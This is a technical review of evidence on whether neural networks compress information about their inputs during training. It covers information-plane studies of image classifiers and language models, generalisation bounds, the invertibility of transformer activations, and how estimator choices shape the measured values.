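Nothnagel and Geiger tested whether compressed layers did better by comparing I(X;T) at the end of training with accuracy on the validation images, which the network had not trained on. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A negative value means that networks with less information about the input tended to be more accurate, as the compression theory predicts, and a positive value means the opposite. The table gives examples for the last hidden layer.

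| Dataset | Network | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Layers of 1,024, 20, 20, 20 and 10 units | −0.76 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, then 120, 84 and 10 binary units | −0.64 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional, then 50, 50 and 10 binary units | −0.26 |
| 2017 task | Layers of 10, 8, 6 and 4 units | +0.55 |
| FashionMNIST | Layers of 50, 10 and 10 units | +0.77 |
| MNIST | "Hourglass" that narrows and widens again | +0.78 |
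| FashionMNIST | "Bottleneck" with one narrow layer | +0.86 |

Of the 19 correlations they report, 16 are statistically significant, 12 of them positive and four negative. The other three, including the −0.26 in the table, could be due to chance. Because some of the correlations come from different layers of the same networks, the significant ones can't be counted as 12 independent results against compression and four in favor.

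Differences in layer width also explain the highest positive values. The bottleneck and hourglass groups combine networks whose narrowest layer has between 2 and 10 binary units. Two binary units have four possible patterns, so the layers after them can distinguish at most four of the ten classes, and accuracy cannot be much above 40%. The narrow layer limits both information and accuracy in such networks. They show that a layer can hold too little information, which nobody disputes.

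Nothnagel and Geiger give a similar explanation for the mixed results overall. A layer can hold little information because it has dropped irrelevant details or because it lacks details the task requires. In the CIFAR-10 group with a correlation of −0.26, accuracy first rose and then fell as they strengthened weight decay.

Suppose five networks, in order of increasing weight decay, hold 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 bits of information and reach accuracies of 60%, 65%, 70%, 64% and 58%. The correlation between information and accuracy is −1 for the first three networks and +1 for the last three. Its sign depends on which strengths of weight decay the researcher tries, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if only the information changed.

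Not all the results fit this explanation. In the MNIST group with the correlation of −0.76, stronger weight decay raised the information and lowered the accuracy. Nothnagel and Geiger found this surprising and left it for later work. They also acknowledge that they studied only the narrowest layers of small networks. In the first network in the table, they could not measure the layers of 1,024 and 20 units, where most of the compression may happen.

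### Networks with dropout

Dropout is widely used, unlike binary networks. Standard dropout switches off each unit with a fixed probability whenever the network processes a training example. Adilova, Geiger and Fischer (2023), in *Information Plane Analysis for Dropout Neural Networks*, asked whether this is enough to make I(X;T) finite.

Randomly switching units off, as dropout does, doesn't make the information finite when the inputs are continuous. If a layer has ten units and each stays on half the time, all ten stay on in one pass out of 1,024 on average. On those passes the layer outputs its exact activations, which carry infinite information, so the average over all passes is also infinite. Not knowing which units were on can reduce the information by at most 10 bits, one for each unit.

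Another form of dropout multiplies each activation by a random number drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian with mean 1. Adilova and colleagues proved that I(X;T) is then finite for ReLU networks if the inputs are bounded and no small region of inputs is extremely likely. The proof needs a condition like this because multiplying by noise has no effect on an activation of zero and very little on one close to zero. Adilova and colleagues extended the result to tanh and other smooth activation functions in their 2026 paper on geometric compression. These results apply while the noise is on, but networks usually make their final predictions with dropout off, which makes the information infinite again.

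The 2023 experiments used Gaussian dropout in two networks trained on MNIST (97% and 99% accuracy) and one trained on CIFAR-10 (94%). To estimate I(X;T), the researchers modelled the layer as a mixture of Gaussians, one for each input, with a width proportional to the size of each activation. In all three networks the information fell substantially during training. Binned estimates for the same networks showed no compression.

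To explain the difference, Adilova and colleagues suggest that there may have been too few samples for binning, or that the compression may not be geometric, meaning that activations lost information without moving closer together.

The second explanation is plausible because this noise grows with the activation. Suppose two equally likely inputs produce activations of 1 and 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 20% of each activation. The noisy value then carries about 0.8 bits of information on which input produced it. If training adds 10 to both activations, they are still 1 apart, but the noise now has a standard deviation of more than 2, and the information drops below 0.05 bits. The same shift would make little or no difference with additive noise or fixed bins. Halving every activation also halves the noise, so compression in these networks cannot come from activations simply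 shrinking.

Other experiments used a version of dropout that learns how much noise to add, with a penalty on I(X;T). A smaller network, with a quarter as many convolutional filters as the larger one, did not compress at one setting of the penalty, and I(X;T) rose throughout training. The larger network compressed clearly under a weak penalty and hardly at all under a strong one, perhaps because the strong penalty kept I(X;T) low from the start. The strongest penalty raised the test error by 5 percentage points.

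I(X;T) was often orders of magnitude larger than I(T;Y), even after compression. These layers therefore kept far more information about the input than about the label, and the networks still classified well. For this reason the researchers consider a link between compression and generalisation questionable, though they did not test it directly.

### Networks that discard nothing until the end

One can test whether compression is necessary without estimating information at all, by building a network that cannot lose any. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, did this for ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They split each layer's activations into two halves, a and b. Leaving aside a rearrangement of the values, the next layer is

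(b, a + F(b)),

where F is an ordinary block of convolutions and ReLU functions. If a = 3, b = 5 and F(5) = 7, the next layer is (5, 10). To go back, one computes F(5) again and subtracts it from 10, which recovers a = 3. F itself does not have to be invertible. Where other networks shrink the image by dropping values, i-RevNet moves them into additional channels.

One version of i-RevNet made errors on 24.7% of the validation images, the same as ResNet, a standard network with a similar number of layers, but it needed 181 million weights instead of 26 million. A version with 29 million weights made errors on 26.7%. The input can be reconstructed from the last convolutional layer with a relative error of about three parts in a million. Only the steps after that layer, which average over the image and compute a score for each class, discard information.

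i-RevNet preserves its input at every stage of training, so a fall in the true I(X;T) of its hidden layers cannot have caused its success. This contradicts Tishby and Zaslavsky's claim that compression is necessary for generalisation, at least for those layers.

The result is compatible with clustering. Jacobsen and colleagues found that both a linear classifier and one that copies the label of the nearest known example could group photographs by class more easily in later layers. The network also responded very unevenly to changes in its input. For a typical photograph, 10,000 of the roughly 150,000 possible directions of change accounted for 97% of the response. A little noise in the last layer would therefore hide most of the other details, so an added-noise estimate could well show compression in a network that has lost no information.

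### Forcing a network to compress

Another test is to impose compression and see whether accuracy improves. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (2016) describes a network for ImageNet with a noisy layer T and a penalty on I(X;T).

| Network | Estimated I(X;T) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy layer with a moderate penalty | About 45 bits | 80.12% |
| Noisy layer without a penalty | More than 10,000 bits | 78.87% |
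| Ordinary layer in place of the noisy one | Not given | 78.75% |
| Original, unmodified network | Not given | 80.4% |

The penalty improved accuracy by 1.25 percentage points while reducing the information by a factor of more than 200. This is better evidence of a causal effect than a correlation would be, because the researchers changed the penalty and kept the design the same. But the penalty also encourages the network to add noise and to place similar images close together, and either may explain the improvement. The original network was also slightly more accurate without any such penalty, and large penalties reduced accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that penalising information can help a particular network, but not that networks trained in the ordinary way generalise because they compress.

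### A bound with a second term

Kawaguchi and colleagues tried to repair the theoretical argument that compression helps. The earlier bound on the generalisation gap grew with 2^I(X;T) and failed when the network learned its layers from the training data. They first proved a better version for layers that were fixed beforehand, for example by training on a different dataset. With m training examples, the gap grows roughly as

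√( (I(X;T|Y) + 1) / m ).

This bound grows with the square root of the information instead of exponentially. It also counts only the redundant information I(X;T|Y), which can fall to zero without any loss of information about the label.

For layers learned from the same training data, they added a second term:

√( (I(X;T|Y) + I(φ;S) + 1) / m ).

Here φ is the part of the network up to layer T, S is the training set, and I(φ;S) is the information that the learned layers contain about which examples were in S. The encoder of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues memorises its training labels, so its I(φ;S) is large and the bound no longer guarantees that it will do well on new images.

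The proof assumes that the loss is bounded and that there are finitely many possible inputs and networks, as on a real computer. If activations are continuous, one can bin them and add to the bound twice the largest change in loss that binning could cause. Wider bins reduce the information but increase this extra term, so making the bins very wide does not by itself improve the bound.

The second term can make the bound useless in practice. If different training sets almost always lead to different weights, the exact weights identify the training set, and I(φ;S) is the entropy of all m examples together. Dividing by m leaves the entropy of one example, which doesn't shrink as the training set grows. For an image, this entropy is many bits, so the bound on the gap is trivial. Much like I(X;T) in a deterministic network, I(φ;S) becomes manageable only if one treats the weights as uncertain.

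#### How well the terms predict the gap

Kawaguchi and colleagues did this by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the weights late in training. They trained 540 networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, varying the design, batch size and strength of weight decay. They added noise to the activations only when measuring them. The table gives the correlation of several quantities with the gap between test and training loss.

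| Quantity | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| I(X;T\|Y), averaged over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 |
| I(X;T\|Y), smallest value of any layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Information about the training set in the whole network | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| Sum of both terms, smallest value of any layer | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The sum predicts the gap best, which supports the form of the bound, but it ranks networks barely better than the redundant information alone. On a small artificial task, with 216 models and a constraint that held the estimated I(X;T) roughly constant, the best combination had a linear correlation of only 0.41.

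These results don't necessarily contradict those of Nothnagel and Geiger, because the two groups predicted different things. A network can have a small gap and still do badly on both training and new examples. For example, a network that ignores its input has no information about it and almost no gap, but identifies only one digit in ten. Low information can therefore go with both a small gap and low accuracy.

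The CIFAR-10 correlations do not show that compression causes the smaller gap either. Weight decay and the other training settings can affect both, and the information is measured by adding noise, so it partly reflects how the activations cluster. In another experiment, Kawaguchi and colleagues penalised information during training and measured it with bins, and the information measures then predicted the gap less well. If low information directly caused a small gap, one might expect the relationship to survive when training forces the information down. The result is only weak evidence against a causal effect, since a penalty may also make the networks more alike, which lowers any correlation.

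In their study of about 500 networks, Adilova and colleagues hypothesise that generalisation may itself influence both information and clustering, but they have not tested this. To get networks that differed in both information and clustering, they had to include some that slightly overfitted or underfitted.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2024), in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning*, consider the bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues unconvincing and propose to replace I(X;T) altogether. They ask how long a description of the activations for the training set and an equally large test set has to be, using a code that treats the two sets alike. For K classes, their bound on the average gap is

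2 √( (2L + K + 2) / m ),

where L is the length of the description. If a network has memorised its training images, their activations follow a different pattern from those of new images, and no such code describes both sets briefly. A version that allows small errors in the description gives low values when the activations form a few tight clusters. Unlike I(X;T), L can stay finite in a deterministic network with continuous activations, and it depends on whether new inputs fall into the same clusters as the training inputs.

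## Do large image and language models compress?

The networks with rounded, binary or noisy units were small enough for researchers to measure mutual information almost directly. For larger networks, researchers have had to replace the activations or the input with something simpler. Studies of image classifiers summarised the activations by their similarities or by a short code. The largest study of language models also replaced the full text with its last few words.

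### Image classifiers

Wickstrøm, Løkse and colleagues (2019), in *Information Plane Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Matrix-Based Rényi's Entropy*, estimated entropy using only the similarities between activations. Their method computes an N×N matrix of similarities between a layer's activations for N images, scales it so that its diagonal adds up to 1, and takes an entropy of its eigenvalues. This entropy ranges from zero, when all the activations are alike and only one eigenvalue is nonzero, to log₂ N, when all are unlike and every eigenvalue is 1/N. The size of the matrix doesn't depend on the number of units in the layer, so the method can handle wide layers. A kernel width determines how close two activations must be to count as alike.

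A later study by the same group applied this to VGG16, a 16-layer image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) report in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* that it found a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, and that the estimates obeyed the data processing inequality in all but one layer. If the images all count as dissimilar, the estimate of I(X;T) reduces to the entropy of the layer's similarity matrix. A fall in the estimate then means that activations have become more similar at the chosen kernel width, as clustering would produce.

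Butakov, Tolmachev and colleagues (2023), in *Information Bottleneck Analysis of Deep Neural Networks via Lossy Compression*, stayed closer to the standard definition. They added a little noise to the layers, as Goldfeld and colleagues had done, and then trained an autoencoder, a network that turns data into a short code and reconstructs the data from it. They estimated the mutual information from the codes with conventional entropy estimators. Using the codes in place of the original data doesn't change the mutual information if the codes lose nothing.

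A code that reconstructs images well can still lose the information that a layer holds about them. Suppose an input consists of two independent numbers, A with variance 100 and B with variance 1, and the layer outputs B plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The best one-number linear code for reconstruction keeps A and drops B. It preserves 99% of the variance but none of the 6.6 bits that the layer holds about the input. Butakov and colleagues proved that a loss like this can be arbitrarily large, but the estimate is unaffected if the code discards only independent noise.

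Estimates for a convolutional network trained on MNIST showed several fitting and compression phases instead of one of each. The shifts between phases seemed to coincide with changes in how fast the loss was falling. The result depends on the size of the noise, the length of the code and the entropy estimator. MNIST images also suit the method because they vary in relatively few ways.

### Soft entropy in language models

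Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) report in *Learning is Forgetting* that large language models go through the two phases described in 2017, gaining information about their input and then losing some of it. Their main example is OLMo2 7B, a model with about 7 billion weights. Its developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

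A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict the next one. At each position, every layer produces a vector of activations that depends on the current token and all the text before it. If X were all of that text, nearly every X would occur only once in a sample, so the analyst could not tell how activations vary for a given X. Conklin and colleagues therefore limit X to a run of one to four tokens ending with the current one. Y is the same number of tokens immediately after X.

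Taking X to be a single token makes I(X;T) finite without noise or bins, because a token has finite entropy. The same token also has different activations in different contexts, so H(T|X) is no longer zero.

The activations are still continuous and high-dimensional, so the entropies need an estimator. Conklin and colleagues used soft entropy, which Conklin (2025), in *Information Structure in Mappings*, introduced as a smoother and cheaper version of binning. It works as follows:

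1. Scale every activation vector to length 1. Each becomes a point on a sphere, and only its direction counts.
2. Pick 100 reference points at random on the same sphere.
3. For each activation t, compute the cosine of its angle to every reference point rᵢ, divide by a temperature ε, and apply a softmax, which turns the results into weights that add up to 1: wᵢ = exp(cos(t, rᵢ)/ε) / Σⱼ exp(cos(t, rⱼ)/ε).
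4. Average the weights over all the tokens in the text. This gives 100 probabilities, and their entropy is the estimate of H(T).
5. Repeat the averaging for each value of X separately, using only the tokens with that value. The average of these entropies, weighted by how common each value is, is the estimate of H(T|X). Subtract it from H(T).

Conklin and colleagues average the result over all layers and divide by log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, so that it lies between 0 and 1. They call I(X;T) complexity and I(T;Y) expressivity.

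The temperature plays the part of a bin width. Suppose there are two equally common tokens, and that activations for the first always point at 0° on a circle and those for the second at 90°. The true mutual information is 1 bit. With four reference points at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the estimate is:

| Temperature ε | Estimated I(X;T) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.002 bits |
| 1 | 0.16 bits |
| 0.25 | 0.87 bits |
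| 0.1 | 1.00 bits |

At a high temperature every activation belongs almost equally to every reference point, and the two tokens look the same.

In the thesis, Conklin compared the temperature with the bandwidth of a kernel density estimator and fixed it at 0.01 after trying the method on known distributions. Conklin and colleagues calculate it from the length d of the activation vectors and the number n of reference points, roughly as

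ε = 1 / √(2d ln n).

For vectors of 4,096 numbers and 100 points, the formula gives a temperature of about 0.005. The temperature has to be small because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 0.016. The formula makes models of different widths more comparable, since a fixed temperature would make wider models look more uniform.

### The training of OLMo2 7B

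Conklin and colleagues ran 10,000 text samples from C4, a broad collection of web pages, through the checkpoints. Early in training, both complexity and expressivity rose. At about the time the loss on next-token prediction began to level off, complexity started to fall slowly and kept falling for most of the remaining training, while expressivity at the level of single tokens held steady. When X and Y were longer runs of tokens, both quantities fell in this second phase. Conklin and colleagues suggest this is because the preceding and following text have almost the same distribution, which makes it hard to compress one without the other.

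They describe the late model as close to optimally compressed, meaning close to the line I(T;Y) = I(X;T), where every bit about the input is also a bit about the output. The 32-billion-weight version of OLMo2 also approached this line, but not all other models did.

| Model | Later part of pretraining |
|---|---|
| OLMo2 7B and 32B | Compressed and approached the line |
| OLMo2 1B | Oscillated and moved slowly away from the line |
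| SmolLM2 1.7B | Compressed somewhat but did not approach the line |
| Two smaller SmolLM2 models | Little compression, though the checkpoints start late |
| Pythia 1.4B | Expanded, then compressed |
| Pythia 6.9B | Still expanding late in training |

Conklin and colleagues conclude that a model may need to be large enough for its data before it can compress. They attribute the Pythia results to less training, since those models were trained on only about 7.5% as many tokens as OLMo2 1B. That is plausible, but it means neither size nor the two-phase account alone predicts whether a given model will compress. In the earlier thesis, total soft entropy fell late in training for Pythia 410M but did not fall overall for BERT, a model that fills in missing words.

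*Memorization-Compression Cycles Improve Generalization* uses a different measure, an entropy of a similarity matrix. Its abstract describes language model pretraining as alternating repeatedly between memorisation and compression, rather than going through one phase of each.

### How far the estimates depend on the method

When Conklin and colleagues used 50 reference points instead of 100, they got slightly higher values but the same two phases. The two phases also appeared when they replaced C4 with a set of instructions and responses or with exam questions, and when they weighted every token equally instead of by its frequency. The general shape of the OLMo2 7B curve is therefore fairly robust. But they report no results at other temperatures, and in the two-token example, changing only the temperature moves the estimate from almost zero to the correct value.

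The evidence that soft entropy approximates true entropy is also limited. Conklin tested it on Gaussian distributions with 16 to 256 dimensions, where the exact answer is known, and the errors were small. But Conklin cautions that the comparison needed an extra conversion step, which may introduce errors, and that a network's activations probably look more like mixtures of Gaussians. In a model with 4,096 numbers per activation, the 100 reference points span at most 100 dimensions. A change at right angles to all of them affects the estimate only because activations are rescaled to length 1.

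The measurement is coarse. Across all the openly available models that Conklin and colleagues compared, the highest complexity for single tokens was 0.15, or about 1 bit, while the identity of a token in ordinary English text carries roughly 10 bits. They aim to compare models on the same data, and a consistent underestimate may be good enough for that. They "do not claim" to estimate the entropy of "a model's true latent distribution".

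Distance from the line is harder to interpret than the shape of the curve. The line comes from the data processing inequality, and Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that the true information bottleneck curve generally lies below it. The inequality is also not guaranteed to hold when X is a single token, because it requires T to depend on the text only through X, and T also depends on all the earlier tokens. An activation that encoded only earlier words could hold information about the next token and none about the current one. Its ratio of expressivity to complexity would be infinite, although the supposed maximum is 1.

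With longer runs of tokens, limited sampling pushes the ratio towards 1. In the extreme case, each run of tokens before or after the current position occurs only once in the sample. H(T|X) and H(T|Y) are then averages over the same single activations, so they are equal. I(X;T) and I(T;Y) are therefore equal too, and any network would look optimal. Conklin and colleagues found that estimates for up to three tokens began to settle by 5,000 samples, and they treat the four-token values as noisy. But many three-token runs are rare in a sample of this size, so some of the apparent improvement with longer context probably comes from this bias, though it does not readily explain why OLMo2 1B and 7B differ on the same text.

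### Complexity and benchmark scores

Conklin and colleagues also compared 47 finished models from six families with their average scores on six benchmarks. They used single tokens for X and Y, which makes sampling bias less of a problem.

| Quantity | Rank correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity, I(X;T) | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, I(T;Y) | 0.08 (not significant) |
| Ratio of expressivity to complexity | 0.52 |
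| Information about human preferences | 0.76 |

Models with less information about the current token therefore tended to score better, and the ratio predicted scores even better. However, the ratio had a correlation of only 0.07 with how well models follow precise instructions, such as a required word count. The quantity in the last row measures how well activations distinguish responses that raters preferred from those they rejected. Preferred responses in that dataset are often also more accurate, which may be why this quantity predicts scores on mathematics and factual knowledge.

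A rank correlation of 0.52 is weak evidence that compression improves performance, although it is impressive for a measure computed from general web text, without any of the benchmark questions. Models from one family share training data and methods, so 47 models amount to fewer than 47 independent cases. Families also use different tokenisers, which split text differently, so X is not quite the same variable in each. A better model may simply use more context. Its activations for a given token would then vary more from one sentence to the next, which raises H(T|X) and lowers the measured complexity.

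Conklin and colleagues found further support for this explanation in the same study when they separated the contribution of each extra token of context. Better models had proportionally less information about the current token and more about the tokens before it. These models are mainly giving the current token a smaller share of their activations, rather than discarding their input.

### Different prompts have different activations

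Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that a standard transformer language model gives any two different prompts different activations at the last token, with probability one over the random initial weights.

The proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' activations as a function of the weights. The operations in a transformer are smooth enough to make this function real-analytic, which means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as a polynomial in one variable is either zero everywhere or has finitely many roots. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the function is not zero everywhere. Random initial weights therefore have zero probability of giving both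 prompts the same activations. A step of gradient descent cannot map a region of weights with volume onto a set without any, so training does not make the activations coincide either.

They also looked for collisions in practice. Among 100,000 prompts, which form about 5 billion pairs, they found none in any layer of the six models tested. The closest two prompts in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Part of this increase may only reflect longer activation vectors in later layers. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every possible token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. Rounding the weights to 4 or 8 bits did not produce any in the models they tried.

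The theorem assumes exact real numbers and plain or stochastic gradient descent, whereas large language models usually train with variants of Adam. The searches for collisions help address this gap because they used ordinary trained models. Finite precision matters more for long prompts. An activation of 4,096 numbers stored at 16 bits each has 65,536 bits. A token from a vocabulary of 128,000 can carry up to 17 bits, so beyond about 3,900 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible activations, and some prompts must share an activation. But real text is far more predictable than random tokens, and the activations at all positions together can store many more bits.

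If each activation identifies its whole prompt, it also identifies the prompt's last token. In exact arithmetic, the true I(X;T) then equals H(X) at every checkpoint, and the true I(T;Y) equals the information the full context provides about Y. Choosing a token for X makes both quantities finite, but they still cannot change during training. Apart from any small loss to rounding, the two phases in OLMo2 7B must therefore come from how the activations are arranged relative to the temperature and the reference points.

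### Recovering the input

Distinct activations could still be useless in practice if they differed only in distant decimal places. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) uses a similarly practical standard, treating a model as invertible when someone can actually find a way to invert it. The paper notes that the operations inside a transformer are not invertible for arbitrary vectors, and that the models are invertible only if their inputs are restricted to real token sequences.

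Nikolaou and colleagues found an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers short prompts from a language model's activations. It requires the model's weights and the activations at every position of one layer. SIPIT tries candidates for the first token until the computed activation matches the observed one, then repeats this for each later token, keeping the tokens it has already found. It uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, taking 28 seconds each on average. It also works when the observed activations contain small errors, as long as the errors are less than half the distance between the activations of the two closest candidates.

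Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, used a slower search on the last layer of GPT-2 and recovered 66.9% of 10-token prompts exactly. This rose to 97.5% with twice as many optimisation steps and up to 10,000 candidate tokens instead of 2,000. Most failures involved common function words, whose representations lie close together. The failures were due to the search rather than missing information, since SIPIT recovered every prompt when they ran it for comparison.

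Both methods use the activations at all positions, so they need to recover only one new token from each activation once the earlier tokens are known. Recovering a whole prompt from its last activation alone is much harder, and Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient method to future work.

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) gave vision-language models an image and asked whether it contained a certain object, with a one-word answer required. An ideal summary for this task would hold 1 bit. Simple linear classifiers could predict almost everything tested from the best layer, including the colours and number of objects, which were irrelevant to the question. They had more difficulty with the object's position. The two final scores for "yes" and "no" contained much less information, mainly about things that affect the answer, such as how blurred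 the image was. A larger set of the model's top scores again contained unrequested details, such as the object's material. Most of the narrowing therefore happens at the output. Those details may also be useful for a follow-up question, so it is unclear what a general-purpose model should discard.

Spiridonov and colleagues tested how well a linear decoder could reconstruct small patches of a layer's input from that layer's output in image classifiers. In seven of nine networks trained on ImageNet, the decoder recovered nearly 100% of the input variance at the first layer whose filters cover more than one pixel, but only 10% to 40% at the last such layer. The best predictor of recovery was the number of independent directions in the input relative to the number of output channels. Training was not the main reason for the drop, since layers with random weights often gave similar values. Across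 13 models, the average difference between trained and random weights ranged from −10 to +4 percentage points.

However, a layer that holds more information about its input does not always allow better reconstruction. Suppose an input has one direction with variance 100 and ten directions with variance 1, and the layer's output has noise with variance 0.01. A layer that passes on only the large direction allows a decoder to recover about 91% of the variance, but holds only 6.6 bits. A layer that passes on only the ten small directions allows it to recover 9%, but holds 33 bits. Spiridonov and colleagues found similar cases when they modelled the inputs to real layers as Gaussian. In two layers of ResNet18, the trained filters held less information than random ones but allowed better reconstruction when there was little noise.

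### Telling loss from a change of geometry

The measured information can fall while every prompt stays recoverable. For example, on the earlier circle with four reference points and a temperature of 0.25, suppose two tokens, A and B, each occur equally often in two contexts. Early in training, activations for A point at almost exactly 0° and those for B at 90°, with only a tiny difference between contexts. Later in training, the context affects the activations more.

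| | A, first context | A, second context | B, first context | B, second context | Soft-entropy estimate of I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0° | 0° | 90° | 90° | 0.87 bits |
| Late | 0° | 80° | 10° | 90° | 0.001 bits |

All four activations are distinct at both times, so the true information stays at 1 bit about the token and 2 bits about the token and its context together. The estimated information about the token drops almost to zero because activations now lie closer to those of the other token in the same context than to those of the same token in the other context. This change also makes the context easier to read from the activations.

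Conklin and colleagues measured how strongly the current token determines the general direction of an activation, while Nikolaou and colleagues tested whether any difference between prompts survives. Their results can be consistent because a model can reorganise its activations around context and still keep every prompt distinct.

Researchers can distinguish real information loss from a change in geometry by trying to recover prompts at different points in training. For example, they could compare OLMo2 7B at its highest measured complexity with the same model at the end of pretraining, using the same prompts, layer and search budget. If recovery remains perfect while the soft entropy estimate falls, only the geometry has changed. If recovery gets worse, they should repeat the test with larger budgets and stronger decoders, because the information may still be there but be harder to extract.

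Adding increasing amounts of noise to the activations would make the test more informative. The researcher would record how much noise prevents recovery of the prompt and how much damages the model's next-token predictions. If late in training, but not earlier, the predictions survive noise that makes prompts unrecoverable, the model has stopped depending on the details that distinguish one prompt from another. That would be close to what Tishby and Zaslavsky meant by compression. The published checkpoints make this comparison possible, but Nikolaou and colleagues inverted only finished models, and Conklin and colleagues did not try to recover the text.

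## How much of a measured value comes from the network?

A measured I(X;T) depends on the network and on five things the analyst supplies: the distribution of the inputs, the variable called X, the resolution, the estimator and the number of samples. More data reduces only some of their effects.

| The analyst's choice | Example of its effect | Does more data remove the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Input distribution | I(X;T) is infinite for a tanh layer with continuous inputs, but log₂ N if N images are the only possible inputs | No |
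| Variable called X | The whole input, only its irrelevant part, or a single token | No |
| Resolution | 30 bins or 256 | No |
| Estimator | A small critic misses a complicated dependence | Only if the estimator can represent the dependence |
| Number of samples | A plug-in estimate cannot exceed log₂ N | Yes, once there are many samples per pattern |

The input distribution, X and the resolution determine which quantity the analyst is measuring, so two accurate estimates can differ.

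The choice of input distribution alone can change the measured value enormously. Geiger notes that a digital pixel takes only 256 values per colour, although it is reasonable to model it as continuous. An MNIST image has 784 8-bit pixels, so its entropy is at most 6,272 bits. For the same tanh layer, I(X;T) may be infinite if the analyst treats pixels as continuous, an unknown number up to 6,272 bits if the analyst counts their levels, or 13.3 bits if the analyst takes 10,000 images as the whole distribution.

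The choice of images also affects I(T;Y). Geiger points out that training and validation images can give different estimates, and that overfitting can show up as a fall in the validation estimate.

### Rescaling a layer

Suppose a hidden unit multiplies a standard normal input X by a weight w, and the analyst adds standard normal noise. Then T = wX + noise, and

I(X;T) = ½ log₂(1 + w²).

The next layer multiplies the unit's exact activation by a weight v, so the network's output is vwX. Multiplying w by 10 and dividing v by 10 changes the measured information but leaves the output the same for every input.

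| w | v | Output | I(X;T) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | X | 0.5 bits |
| 10 | 0.1 | X | 3.3 bits |
| 100 | 0.01 | X | 6.6 bits |

Saxe and colleagues describe this family of linear networks in an appendix. (The formula printed there omits the ½, which doubles the values but doesn't affect the argument.) All the networks in the family generalise identically because they compute the same function, so the measured information cannot by itself explain how well a network generalises. The same problem occurs in ReLU networks, because multiplying a ReLU unit's input by 10 also multiplies its output by 10.

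An analyst can remove the dependence on w by scaling the resolution with the activations. If the noise's standard deviation is always a tenth of the activation's, I(X;T) is 3.3 bits at every w. Adaptive bins also work, as does dividing each unit's range into a fixed number of bins. The value still depends on the chosen fraction or number of bins.

A binned estimate also depends on outliers. If one activation of a ReLU unit is ten times larger than all the others, dividing the range into 30 bins leaves the others in about three. Binning each unit separately also makes the estimate depend on how the layer mixes its inputs. Suppose the input is two independent standard normal numbers, a and b. One linear layer outputs (a, b) and another outputs (a, a + 0.1b). The next layer can recover b in the second case by subtracting the first activation from the second and multiplying by 10, so both networks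 can compute the same outputs. But with two equally full bins per unit, the measured information is 2 bits for the first layer and only 1.2 bits for the second, because the second layer's two activations nearly always have the same sign.

Scaling the noise with the activations still makes a fall in the estimate easier to interpret. Geiger notes that the fall can then result from the activations clustering, but not from them shrinking.

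### Real noise and assumed noise

A biological neuron's response to the same stimulus varies, and an experimenter can measure this variation by repeating the stimulus. The variation limits how much information about the stimulus reaches other neurons. A deterministic network always gives the same response to the same input, so no experiment can show how much noise to assume when estimating mutual information.

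If the noise in the unit with w = 10 is physically present, finer bins bring the information closer to 3.3 bits but never above it. Amplifying the noisy response a hundredfold does not change the information, because the signal and the noise grow together. If the unit is deterministic, finer bins raise the information without limit. Amplifying its activation a hundredfold before the analyst adds noise raises the information by 6.6 bits.

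Neuroscientists also make choices that affect the result, such as which stimuli to present and which features of the response to record. Some of the variation they treat as noise may come from things they did not measure, such as how alert the animal was. But once they have made these choices, the mutual information has a finite value, and better data can bring their estimate closer to it.

### Can the network supply the resolution?

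The analyst would have less to choose if the resolution came from the network itself. Numerical precision is one candidate, since a real network rounds its activations. It also passes the rescaling test fairly well, because floating-point numbers have a fixed number of significant digits, so multiplying activations by a power of two normally doesn't make different ones coincide. But full precision is too fine to show much. On the 2017 task, the measured value stayed nearly constant at 12 bits. Precision also depends on the hardware, and engineers can often run a trained network at 16-bit precision instead of 32-bit with little effect on its answers, even though more activations may then coincide.

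Noise used in training is a better candidate, because the network has to perform well despite it. Standard dropout doesn't help, since it leaves I(X;T) infinite with activation functions like tanh. Adilova and colleagues proved that this holds even if units are not dropped independently, unless dropout always cuts the layer off from the input. Gaussian dropout can give a finite value that doesn't change when a layer is rescaled. However, engineers choose the strength of dropout to improve accuracy and usually turn dropout off for predictions, so the value describes the network in training rather than the one people use.

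Achille, Paolini and Soatto (2019), in *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?*, base the measurement's resolution on what the rest of the network uses. They start from the Fisher information matrix F, which describes how strongly small changes in the weights affect the network's output probabilities. They then imagine adding Gaussian noise with covariance βF⁻¹ to the weights, so the less a weight affects the output, the more noise it receives. The "effective information" in a layer is the mutual information between the input and the activations computed with these noisy weights. It excludes details that small, harmless changes to the weights would destroy, even if a separate decoder could read those details from the exact activations.

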